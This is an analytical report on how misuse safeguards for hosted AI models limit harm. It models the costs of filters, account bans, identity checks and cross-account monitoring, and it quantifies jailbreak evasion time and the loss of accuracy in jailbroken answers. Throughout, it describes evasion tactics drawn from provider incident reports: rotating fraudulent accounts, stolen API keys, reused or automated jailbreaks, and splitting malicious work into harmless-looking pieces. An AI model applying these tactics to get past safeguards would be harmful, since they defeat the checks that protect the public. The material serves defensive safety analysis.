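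### The record that failed tries leave

The number of tries a filter blocks depends on whether it reads requests or answers. In the opening example, the user makes 10,000 tries for each success. A filter that reads requests and catches 99% of them would flag about 9,900. A filter that reads only answers has nothing to flag on the 99% of tries that the model refuses. Of the 100 answers the model does give, it would flag about 99 and miss one. The user has the same chance of success with either filter, but the first gives the provider a hundred times as many warnings.

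In 2026, Davies and co-authors reported that an automated search had defeated a leading filter after about 660,000 queries, many of which the filter flagged. At one cent each, the queries would cost $6,600, which a determined group could afford. A single account limited to 1,000 requests a day would need almost two years to send them.

A filter that judges each request separately does not use the record of earlier requests. The 600,000th query is as likely to get through as if it were the first, even if the same account has already set off thousands of alarms. To make earlier failures count against later tries, the provider has to link them to an account or a person, which the user will try to prevent by spreading queries over many accounts.

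## Do account bans and identity checks limit the number of tries?

A ban limits the number of tries only if the banned user has trouble getting another account. When a misuse classifier blocks a request, the user loses one try and can make the next at the same price, but closing the account also prevents every later try from it. Even a patient, well-funded user soon runs out of tries if no replacement account is available. If a replacement costs a few dollars, the ban does little more than add that amount to the user's expenses.

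### The arithmetic of bans

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, leads the provider to ban the account with probability b, or does neither. Let S be the chance that a user with one account ever succeeds. After a try that does neither, the user is back at the start, so S = p + (1 − p − b)S, which gives

S = p/(p + b).

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding (p) and a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a ban (b), the user's chance of succeeding before being banned (S) is about 2%. The formula doesn't include the number of tries, so a more patient user has no better chance. Without bans, the same user would almost certainly succeed eventually.

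Now suppose the user can replace a banned account at price A. Each try costs c, and with probability b the user also has to pay A. If E is the average cost of a success, then E = c + bA + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = (c + bA)/p.

Bans therefore add bA to the cost of each try. At one cent a try and with b = 1/20, a success costs $10 without bans, $260 with $5 accounts and about $5,010 with $100 identities, not counting the first account. The table compares these figures with those for a provider that takes 50 times as long to ban an account.

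| Price of a new account | Account lasts 20 tries on average | Account lasts 1,000 tries on average |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $260 per success | $15 per success |
| $100 | $5,010 per success | $110 per success |
| No replacement available | 2% chance of ever succeeding | 50% chance of ever succeeding |

For a given speed of detection, the strength of a ban depends on the price of a new identity. Someone who runs the weights privately has no account to lose, so b is zero and the cost is still c/p.

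About 35 identities restore an even chance of success, because the chance that all of them fail is (50/51)^35, or 50%. They could belong to one person or to 35 different people. If 1,000 people each tried with a single identity, about 20 would succeed. One person could also hold accounts with five providers, which would raise the chance of success from 2% to 9% if the providers had equally strong defences and did not share their bans.

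Bans and filters together block more misuse than either does alone. On the uneven list of requests described earlier, where α = 0.4 and β = 4, someone who used one account per request would get answers to 43% of them before a ban at b = 1/20. Adding a filter that misses 1 try in 100 at random would cut that to under 2%. With the same filter but no bans, someone who made 10,000 tries at each request would get answers to 74% of them.

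A misuse project that needs many answers is more exposed to bans, because the account has to stay open until the last one. If each try has a chance p of getting an answer and a chance b of getting the account banned, the chance of getting m answers from one account is (p/(p + b))^m. Suppose the user has a universal jailbreak, so that p = 0.9, and needs 50 answers. The chance of getting them all is 95% if b is 1/1,000, 58% if b is 1/100 and 7% if b is 1/20. A provider that bans the account on only one try in 20 can therefore stop most long projects, as long as the user cannot return.

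The same applies to an automated search for a jailbreak. The 660,000-query search described earlier cost $6,600 in fees. If accounts had lasted 20 queries on average, the search would have used up 33,000 of them. That would have added $165,000 at $5 per account, or $3.3 million at $100 per identity. If accounts had lasted 1,000 queries, the search would have needed only 660, adding $3,300 at $5 each.

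### How providers find misuse, and how late

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected, so it shows how enforcement can work and fail but not how often it succeeds.

Anthropic's investigations have started with its own classifiers and with tips from outsiders. In May 2026, a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to alter the chikungunya virus. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. In another case, researchers who track the Russian Wagner Group tipped off Anthropic about a propaganda operation. A third investigation, into fake political posts in Kenya, began when OpenAI warned Anthropic about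 a user who had returned to OpenAI's service after OpenAI took enforcement action against them.

Several users had weeks of access before a ban. One researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Criminals used a stolen API key (a code that identifies a paying customer's software) for about three weeks, and a hacktivist ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. At an assumed 1,000 requests a day, three weeks allows 21,000 tries. If accounts last three weeks on average, a user whose chance of success per try is p = 1/1,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding before a ban.

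Some projects finish too quickly for a ban to matter. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. The shared account served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A ban also doesn't remove what a user already has. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on the agency's own machines with a local model.

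OpenAI's published cases follow a similar course. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, describes activity that began in the first week of July. It does not give the date of the ban, so the campaign may have lasted up to about 12 weeks. *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) reports a ban on a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China and reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

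The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of how many people providers stop. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail to study, and one person may have held several of the accounts.

### How banned users return

In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform for life scientists, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the platform's traffic, and warned other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was using new subscriptions under fresh identities, and the platform's customers were still reaching Claude through partner companies that keep no record of requests.

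The ban and the filter changed what the platform could offer. Its developer started using another company's more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would refuse. The virus research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results. A banned user may therefore lose the best model, or only its help with the most sensitive requests, and still get enough help from other models to continue.

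OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that was probably Russian. The operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work. Warnings between providers help because they leave a banned user fewer places to start again.

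Bans are less effective against people who use stolen access. A thief with someone else's API key pays nothing for each try, and the activity appears under the owner's name. If the provider closes the account, the owner loses service and the thief needs another key. Anthropic describes a criminal market for keys taken from hacked computers, public code and phone apps, in which resellers switch to new keys as the old ones run out. For a buyer in this market, c and A may both be far below the provider's listed prices.

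### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

The best evidence on how many accounts one organisation can obtain comes from distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic attributes several unauthorised distillation campaigns to Chinese AI companies. In the table, an exchange is one request and its answer.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
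| Moonshot | 5,380 in one network | over 23 million exchanges, May to July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | more than 1,500 | over 400,000 exchanges in 20 days |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in 10 days through one pipeline |

These companies compete with Anthropic, and the attributions are Anthropic's own. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites other reports of similar methods, including an advisory from US government agencies about industrial-scale campaigns that switch automatically to another route when they lose access, and an earlier Anthropic report of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

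When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts it attributes to Alibaba, traffic quickly moved to the second. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Total traffic averaged roughly 270 exchanges per account for Xiaomi and 2,800 for Zhipu. If every account had been banned, b would have been between about 1/2,800 and 1/270, far below the 1/20 in the illustration.

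Someone who repeatedly asked for help with weapons would probably lose an account much sooner than a distillation campaign would, because most distillation requests are ordinary coding or reasoning tasks, which a misuse classifier isn't meant to flag. The campaigns also had the money and staff of large companies. At an assumed $100 per identity, 5,000 accounts would cost $500,000, which a company training a leading model could easily afford. For a lone user, even the $3,500 for 35 identities might be a serious obstacle.

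But a person doesn't need a company's resources to get a few dozen accounts. One man in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and an Iranian operation used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single operator. Neither case shows what the accounts cost. In the illustration, 29 identities would give a 44% chance of success. Providers often sell to resellers and proxy services without knowing it, and Anthropic found the same proxy networks serving several unrelated organisations. A small user can therefore rent access that someone else has obtained in bulk.

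### Linking accounts to one another

A provider can make replacing accounts more expensive by closing related accounts together. If a user runs a pool of k accounts and loses them all after one detection, the surcharge on each try rises from bA to bkA. With ten $5 accounts and b = 1/20, the average cost of a success in the illustration rises from $260 to $2,510. Someone who uses one account at a time risks only that account, but is limited to one account's rate limit.

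Providers look for connected accounts by checking for shared network addresses, payment details and devices. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them all at once, and it watches new accounts for the habits of banned groups. Careful users can hide much of this information, so Khilar asked whether a provider could find connected accounts from their requests alone.

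Khilar's monitor summarizes the topics of each account's requests, compares them with traffic from recent weeks, and looks for groups of accounts that depart from normal traffic in the same way. A group triggers an alarm if it stands out more than the most unusual group in past weeks. Khilar developed the method on about a million real chat messages, then froze it and tested it on 17 later weeks. He added simulated distillation campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts that were no busier than a typical user's.

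The monitor caught campaigns made of dataset-like questions in 86% to 100% of the test weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In the development data, methods that judged each account separately caught almost none. The best version of the monitor also caught campaigns disguised with ordinary requests in 50% to 96% of the test weeks. Campaigns that escaped every detector were less useful to the attacker, because a small model trained on their answers gained at most 42% as much skill as one trained on answers from an easily detected campaign.

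Coordinated but innocent users limit how often any such monitor can catch a campaign. Suppose a group of legitimate users behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks. Any alarm the campaign would trigger, this group would trigger too. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can therefore catch the campaign at most α/π of the time. With α = 1% and π = 5%, that is at most 20%. Campaigns that relay real customers' requests, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing, may be similarly impossible to distinguish from ordinary use.

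The test was also easier than the task a large provider faces. The 50 added accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group that the monitor examined, whereas on a service with 100,000 accounts they would make up 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that worked reliably when they made up 2.5% or less. In the development data, almost all the accounts the monitor flagged were guilty, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the guilty accounts.

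The method looks more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of the total. However, he assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data. A provider that had already identified some accounts through payment records could use the requests from those accounts to look for the others.

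Repeated tries at a harmful request should be easier to link than distillation queries, because they are versions of one question rather than many different questions. Stateful monitoring, which judges a request together with earlier related ones, can link them across accounts. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that this monitoring stopped standard repeated-query attacks, including best-of-N, but not attacks adapted to it.

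### Identity checks and verified access

An identity check raises A by requiring something that is harder to replace than an email address. It can also give the provider a real name to report to the police, so a person who fears prosecution has more to lose than the price of another account. But people can still replace an account by using a false identity, so the price of a false identity limits how far the check raises A. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who automated sign-ups past identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and took over sessions that real people had just verified.

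Anthropic requires some users to prove their identity when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. Most customers never have to show a document, and an honest customer who is wrongly suspected can keep the account by passing. But the check comes after the suspicious activity, so a user still gets some tries with each new account before having to prove their identity.

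Under verified access, a provider offers its most capable or least restricted model only to people or organisations it has approved in advance. Everyone else gets a weaker or more heavily filtered version. Anthropic does this with its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. It argues that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced capabilities in biology, and says other companies have taken similar steps.

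The misuse cases give this approach some support. Only one case involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, and it was a distillation campaign. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview. The criminal who had tried to defeat identity checks elsewhere also failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, despite trying more than a dozen ways, including an attack on about 30 AI companies in four days. But Fable is open to the public and has strong filters, so restricted access cannot explain its record, and Fable was available for only part of the period.

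Verified access gives criminals new targets. Anthropic reports that they try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. An approved organisation may have hundreds of staff and store its API keys on many machines. Someone who steals one of those keys may face fewer filters than an ordinary customer, and the provider may be slower to suspect the account because it has already approved the organisation.

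### What enforcement costs legitimate users

Providers that ban quickly will ban some innocent people. Suppose a service has a million customers, ten of whom are planning serious harm. If the provider catches all ten and wrongly bans only one honest customer in 10,000, it still bans about 100 honest people, or ten for every dangerous one.

Waiting for several alarms before banning an account reduces these errors for most people. Suppose the provider bans an account after five alarms in one day. The customer in the earlier example sends 200 requests a day and sets off a filter about once in ten days. If false alarms were independent, that customer would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of a ban on any given day. But a virologist who sent as many requests and had 5% of them wrongly flagged would average ten alarms a day and lose the account almost immediately. Bans based on a simple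 count would therefore fall mostly on scientists and security researchers, whose normal work resembles misuse.

Monitoring for coordinated use creates a similar problem. Khilar's development data included innocent groups that used three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of mathematics questions, and these groups set off the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks. Researchers, companies comparing products and students doing the same class assignment could all look like one user with many accounts. Khilar presents the monitor's output as a list for people to review, which is safer than banning accounts automatically but takes staff time.

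Enforcement also reduces privacy. A provider can connect failed tries only if it keeps a record of them, and the platform for life scientists used a service with no data retention to hide its content. Anthropic argues that providers need some retained data to identify misuse in biology, but hospitals, law firms and companies with trade secrets may have good reasons to refuse to let a provider keep theirs. Identity checks add passports and biometric data to the records a provider must protect, and one espionage group in Anthropic's report stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority. People may also avoid asking about an illness or a political threat if the service knows their name.

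Checks can also delay urgent security work. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, criminals went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A defender who waited two days for approval to use a capable model would get access long after the damage was done. Approving security teams in advance would avoid this delay for large organisations, but a small company may not know it needs access until someone attacks it.

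### Stricter checks for dangerous domains only

A provider could limit these burdens by requiring verification only for work that could cause severe harm, such as advanced virology or finding new software vulnerabilities. It could require strong proof of identity and keep detailed records for the small group that needs these capabilities, while most customers would keep easy and fairly private access. In the illustration, raising the price of an identity from $5 to $100 multiplies the cost of a success by about 19, and this increase would apply to only a few subjects.

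Anthropic's biology cases support this approach. Researchers used Claude to design new toxins that might become painkillers or weapons, and the classifier mostly allowed the work, as Anthropic had intended. The company concludes that a filter cannot allow the benefits and prevent the harm when the same technical request could serve either purpose. A provider that also knew who was asking, where they worked and what else they had requested would have more evidence of their purpose.

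Identity is still weak evidence of intent. The scientists in these cases worked at real institutions, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Some researchers may not know the purpose of their work, as happened in the Soviet biological weapons programme. In cybersecurity, one member of a Chinese hacking group had interned at a security company and was applying to another. In a different case, a criminal claimed that two companies he had extorted had also paid him legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws. Either man might have passed a check of his professional background.

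A provider could also screen users by institution, but that would exclude many harmless projects. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Strict requirements would also favour established laboratories over students, independent researchers and people in poorer countries who lack the right paperwork.

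It is also hard to decide which requests belong to a dangerous domain. An Iranian group divided its malware into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the group spread the work over smaller sessions. A check that applies only to dangerous subjects would miss much of this work unless the provider also examined how requests in unrestricted areas fitted together. Examining those requests would bring back some of the monitoring the narrow check was meant to avoid.

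Users who fail a check can switch to another model. Anthropic says employees of Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. The bird flu researcher stayed on older Claude models, which Anthropic judged to have given mostly clerical help. The checks and filters on a provider's best model can therefore reduce the quality of the help a determined user receives, even if the number of tries stays the same. How much they reduce it depends on how capable the best alternative with weaker checks is, including any open-weight model the user can run.

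## How is evasion cost turned into an estimate of harm?

Evasion cost is the time and money a user spends getting past safeguards, on top of the work itself. Two hours of evasion per answer might end a misuse project or barely slow it, depending on how many answers the project needs and how long the person is willing to work. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these quantities into an estimate of expected harm.

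The estimate starts with a hypothetical developer whose hosted assistant would give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to argue that the safeguards keep the added risk below a chosen threshold. Engineers call such an argument and its evidence a safety case. The hypothetical misusers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an effort counts as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks.

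### Measuring evasion time

The developer estimates the time that safeguards add in four steps.

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuse project would need.
2. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent on evasion.
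3. The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because real bans would keep interrupting the testers. It tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot use.
4. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them beyond the tested range.

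Suppose a tester gets 100 requests answered in 150 hours and would have lost four accounts in that time. If replacing each account takes five hours, the evasion time for 100 requests is 170 hours.

The result is conservative only if the testers are at least as skilled and motivated as real misusers. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest paying bonuses for success, excluding testers who own shares in the company, and letting the team use jailbreaks from the internet or black markets.

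### From time to harm

The next part of the method, which the paper calls an uplift model, uses these quantities:

- **p(t)** is the chance that a project succeeds if the person invests time t. It has three versions: p_none without the assistant, p_pre with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post with the safeguards in place.
- **Q** is the number of harmful requests a person makes per day when nothing blocks them.
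- **E(r)** is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, as measured by the red team.
- **f(t)** is the distribution of how long people persist before they give up.
- **a** is the number of attempts per year, and **D** is the average damage from a success.

The central equation is

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, a person who needs r answers takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the same person needs E(r) longer to reach the same chance of success. Safeguards therefore delay success without changing what the person can eventually achieve. E(r) varies between people, so a full calculation averages over that variation.

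Expected annual harm under any of the three conditions is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

which averages the chance of success over the different lengths of time that people persist. The harm the assistant adds is R_post − R_none.

The paper's formula for R_none uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none, which appears to be a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would subtract the harm caused by an unprotected assistant, so any effective safeguard would make the added harm negative, however dangerous the assistant remained.

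### One project under three conditions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A project needs 200 answers, and the person can use 10 a day.

- **No safeguards.** The project takes 200/10 = 20 days.
- **Open weights.** One day of preparation, such as downloading an altered copy of the model, makes it 21 days.
- **Hosted service.** Two hours of evasion per answer adds 400 hours, or 50 days at eight hours a day, for a total of 70 days.

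Suppose the project takes 100 days without an AI assistant. To convert days into harm, suppose 100 people start the project each year, and each has a 10% chance of success if they persist to the end and no chance if they stop earlier. The share of people still working after t days is e^(−t/30) if they persist for 30 days on average, and e^(−t/90) if they persist for 90.

| Condition | Days needed | Successes a year, if people persist 30 days on average | Successes a year, if 90 days |
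|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Open weights | 21 | 5.0 | 7.9 |
| Hosted service | 70 | 1.0 | 4.6 |

The day of preparation prevents almost no harm. The hosted service's safeguards remove 87% of the harm an unprotected assistant would add if people persist for 30 days on average, and 72% if they persist for 90 days. Nobody knows how long different people would persist, and Clymer and colleagues would estimate this by surveying experts.

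If evasion took four hours per answer instead of two, the hosted route would take 120 days, longer than working without the assistant. The equation would then give a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it. A real user would stop using the assistant, so p_post should never be lower than p_none.

The example also leaves out money. Renting the $40-an-hour server described earlier for eight hours a day over 20 days would cost $6,400, which a novice with $30,000 could afford. A host with few checks would charge far less.

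### When a jailbreak can be reused

Without a universal jailbreak, the user spends two hours evading the safeguards for each of 200 answers, and the project takes 70 days. If the user instead spends 40 hours finding a jailbreak that works on every request, the project takes 25 days. If users persist for 30 days on average, this raises the expected number of successes from 1.0 to 4.3 a year, close to the figure for open weights. If somebody else publishes the jailbreak, the project takes 20 days, and the hosted service's safeguards add no protection.

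Once the provider patches a jailbreak, the attacker has to find a new one, so work that would have been done once has to be repeated. If a jailbreak takes F hours to find and yields g answers before the provider blocks it, each answer takes an average of F/g hours.

| Type of evasion | Evasion time for 200 answers | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours for each answer | 400 hours | 70 |
| 40-hour jailbreak, never patched | 40 hours | 25 |
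| 40-hour jailbreaks, each patched after a week (70 answers) | 120 hours | 35 |
| 40-hour jailbreaks, each patched after a day (10 answers) | 800 hours | 120 |

If the provider patches jailbreaks daily, a reusable jailbreak is worse for the user than evading the safeguards one answer at a time. But even a week's delay gives the user most of the reusable jailbreak's benefit. How quickly the provider patches can therefore matter as much as how hard a jailbreak is to find, and the provider can only patch jailbreaks it knows about.

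The hypothetical developer in the paper updates its models and filters every 24 hours, pays rewards for reported jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when they are cheap enough for a novice. During testing it also patches after every few successful requests. Without these patches, a tester who found one jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, which the paper assumes would not help a real novice.

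### Three months to cross the threshold

Clymer and colleagues also simulated what happens if the safeguards suddenly fail. In their simulation, novices start projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears after the assistant has been available for many months. Anyone partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace that an unprotected assistant allows. The researchers ran the simulation many times and averaged the results.

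Risk began to rise when the jailbreak appeared, but it took three months to cross the threshold because people still had to finish their projects. It eventually settled at a higher level. The hypothetical developer promises to fix dangerous deployments within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access, so it would have acted in time.

The three months come from example inputs and are not a general estimate of how long providers have. In the 200-answer project, someone with 100 answers when the jailbreak appeared would finish 10 days later, and someone who started that day would finish in 20, so a one-month response would be too slow to stop either. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to start projects, although a widely publicised one might.

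### What a jailbroken answer is worth

The model counts fulfilled requests, but some of the answers may be useless, like the false successes in the jailbreak tests described earlier. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) therefore separates real successes from irrelevant, unhelpful and incorrect answers.

Researchers can rarely check the quality of dangerous instructions directly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that is lost:

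tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy.

Refusals do not count towards the jailbroken accuracy, so the jailbreak tax measures only the loss of accuracy in the answers that get through. It ranged from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear link to how often a jailbreak succeeded. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some jailbreaks got past the refusals more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Training the model to stop refusing largely preserved its accuracy. People with the weights can therefore avoid most of the loss, but hosted users may not be able to.

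Nikolić and colleagues found that larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached the opposite conclusion with newer models. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. The earlier study compared three sizes of one model family from 2024, so it is weak evidence about models as capable as Opus 4.6.

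The best attacks also reduce accuracy less than the average suggests. Jailbreaks from the automated search method that Davies and co-authors published in 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. They got past Anthropic's current filters, which block most of the 28 jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model much less capable.

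The model still lost some performance on harder work. It lost more on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall, and a selection of jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40% in a preliminary test where it used tools to carry out a longer task.

The effect of lost accuracy on a project depends on whether the user notices mistakes. If the user recognises every wrong answer and asks again, a 7.7% loss raises the evasion time in the 200-answer example from 50 days to 54, and a 33.1% loss raises it to 75. If the user cannot recognise wrong answers, even a small loss can ruin a long project. Suppose ten of the answers must all be right and each is right 95% of the time without a jailbreak, which gives a 60% chance that all ten are right. A 7.7% loss lowers each answer's chance to about 88% and the chance that all ten are right to 27%.

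### Choosing one answer from many

Repeated tries help only a user who can recognise a correct answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines repeated tries when the check for correct answers is imperfect.

Let s be the chance that one answer is correct, and f the chance that a wrong answer passes the user's check. Suppose that correct answers always pass. The user keeps trying until an answer passes, so the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

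s / (s + (1 − s)f).

The number of tries does not appear in this formula. If s is 5% and f is 10%, a hundred answers will include at least one correct answer 99% of the time, but the answer the user accepts will be correct only 34% of the time. For a user who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones, f = 1 and the formula reduces to s, so resampling does not make the accepted answer more likely to be correct.

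A weak model with unlimited tries can therefore do worse than a strong model with one try. Stroebl and colleagues confirmed this on programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set to see which were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set.

More tries also made accepted programs less reliable on average, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving those where wrong programs were most likely to be accepted. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. Mistakes are likely to set a misuser back more in biology than in hacking, where answers are easier to check.

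Later research is consistent with this. Taking the most common answer did not improve gpt-oss's biology results, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that this method helps only when the most common answer is correct. A user could ask a second model to check the answers, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats the errors of repeated checks as correlated, so the same checker may repeat its mistake if asked again.

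Novices have trouble judging answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little biology experience up to 13 hours for difficult questions. Access to several leading models from 2025 raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But when they reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time, and the models alone often scored better than the people using them. On one molecular biology test, people using models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

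In the main version of the evasion test, red-team testers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty and learn how well it scored. This gives them a nearly perfect check, which these novices lacked. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more realistic version, which hides the correct answer from testers and penalises wrong submissions, because a novice would lose time on a wrong answer. The main version is more cautious, but it overstates how quickly a novice could make progress.

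### Do extra requests help?

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. The most doubtful assumption is that a novice can use only a fixed number of answers each day and gains nothing from more.

This assumption is why daily patching is so effective in the example. A person who could write all 200 questions in advance might ask them all on the day the jailbreak first worked. The project would then take 25 days, as it would without a patch, even if the provider blocked the jailbreak the next day. A person whose next question depends on the result of today's experiment could not do this. Extra requests can also help someone compare answers or work out why a step failed.

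The best evidence comes from a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that mimic producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and the models had no misuse classifiers. Over 39 four-hour sessions, 5.2% of those with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance.

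Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Heavier use did not clearly predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), which is consistent with both a substantial benefit and none. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, which involved no laboratory work, scores on most tests rose the longer people worked with the models. The assumption is therefore more plausible for hands-on work, where progress depends on how long experiments take, than for planning or programming.

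The laboratory trial also casts doubt on the assumption that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes. The models gave participants wrong genetic sequences and unsuitable materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. If physical skill is the main obstacle, the assistant adds little, so extra evasion time prevents little harm. However, Hong and colleagues found signs of faster progress through the intermediate steps. The models they tested also date from mid-2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

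### Uneven requests

The equation also assumes that people make the same requests, in the same order, with or without safeguards. But people can skip the requests that the safeguards block most reliably. Suppose that 150 of the 200 answers take half an hour of evasion each and the other 50 take six and a half hours each. The total is still 400 hours, but a person who finds those 50 answers in a library spends only 75 hours on evasion.

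Many requests may need no evasion, because most questions about ordinary laboratory work look harmless. A participant who sent 23 prompts a day and attended all 39 sessions of the trial would have sent about 900 prompts. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The study's questions had legitimate uses, so the result does not show how the safeguards would handle openly harmful requests.

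### When a few answers are enough

Evasion time matters least when a project needs little help. If a project needs only five answers, followed by 60 days of practical work, two hours of evasion per answer adds 10 hours. Open weights take about as long to prepare, at one day, so the kind of access barely affects when the project finishes. Clymer and colleagues recognise that their argument is hard to make for such threats, and for any harm that a person could cause within days of a jailbreak appearing.

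*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that even removable safeguards on open weights can deter opportunistic misuse. An opportunist who gives up after an hour would not have finished a 20-day project anyway, so this deterrence matters mainly for harms that take a few answers from the model and little further work.

### More attempts and larger targets

The harm model treats the number of attempts and the damage from each success as fixed, but an easily available AI model could change both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates how AI affects an attack's chance of success, the number of attacks, and attackers' ability to reach larger and better-defended victims. A criminal who saves time on one attack may use that time to launch another, so an estimate based only on time per project can miss much of the harm.

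In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) also multiply the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then scale the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on the kind of access. The factor is 1 for a public hosted service, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. They chose these factors by judgement, and say the weakest part of their cyber model is the evidence on how well access restrictions work.

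Such a factor can be calculated with the evasion-cost model. In the 200-answer project, open weights add about 7.5 times as much expected harm as the hosted service if people persist for 30 days on average, and about 3.6 times as much if they persist for 90. If there is a published jailbreak that the provider has not patched, the factor falls to just under 1, because the hosted user no longer needs even the day of preparation.

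## What does this mean for arguments about marginal risk?

In the hypothetical 200-answer project, open weights are far more dangerous than a hosted service with working safeguards, but no more dangerous than one with an unpatched jailbreak. Much of the dispute over the marginal risk of open weights arises because each side makes different assumptions about what people could already do without them.

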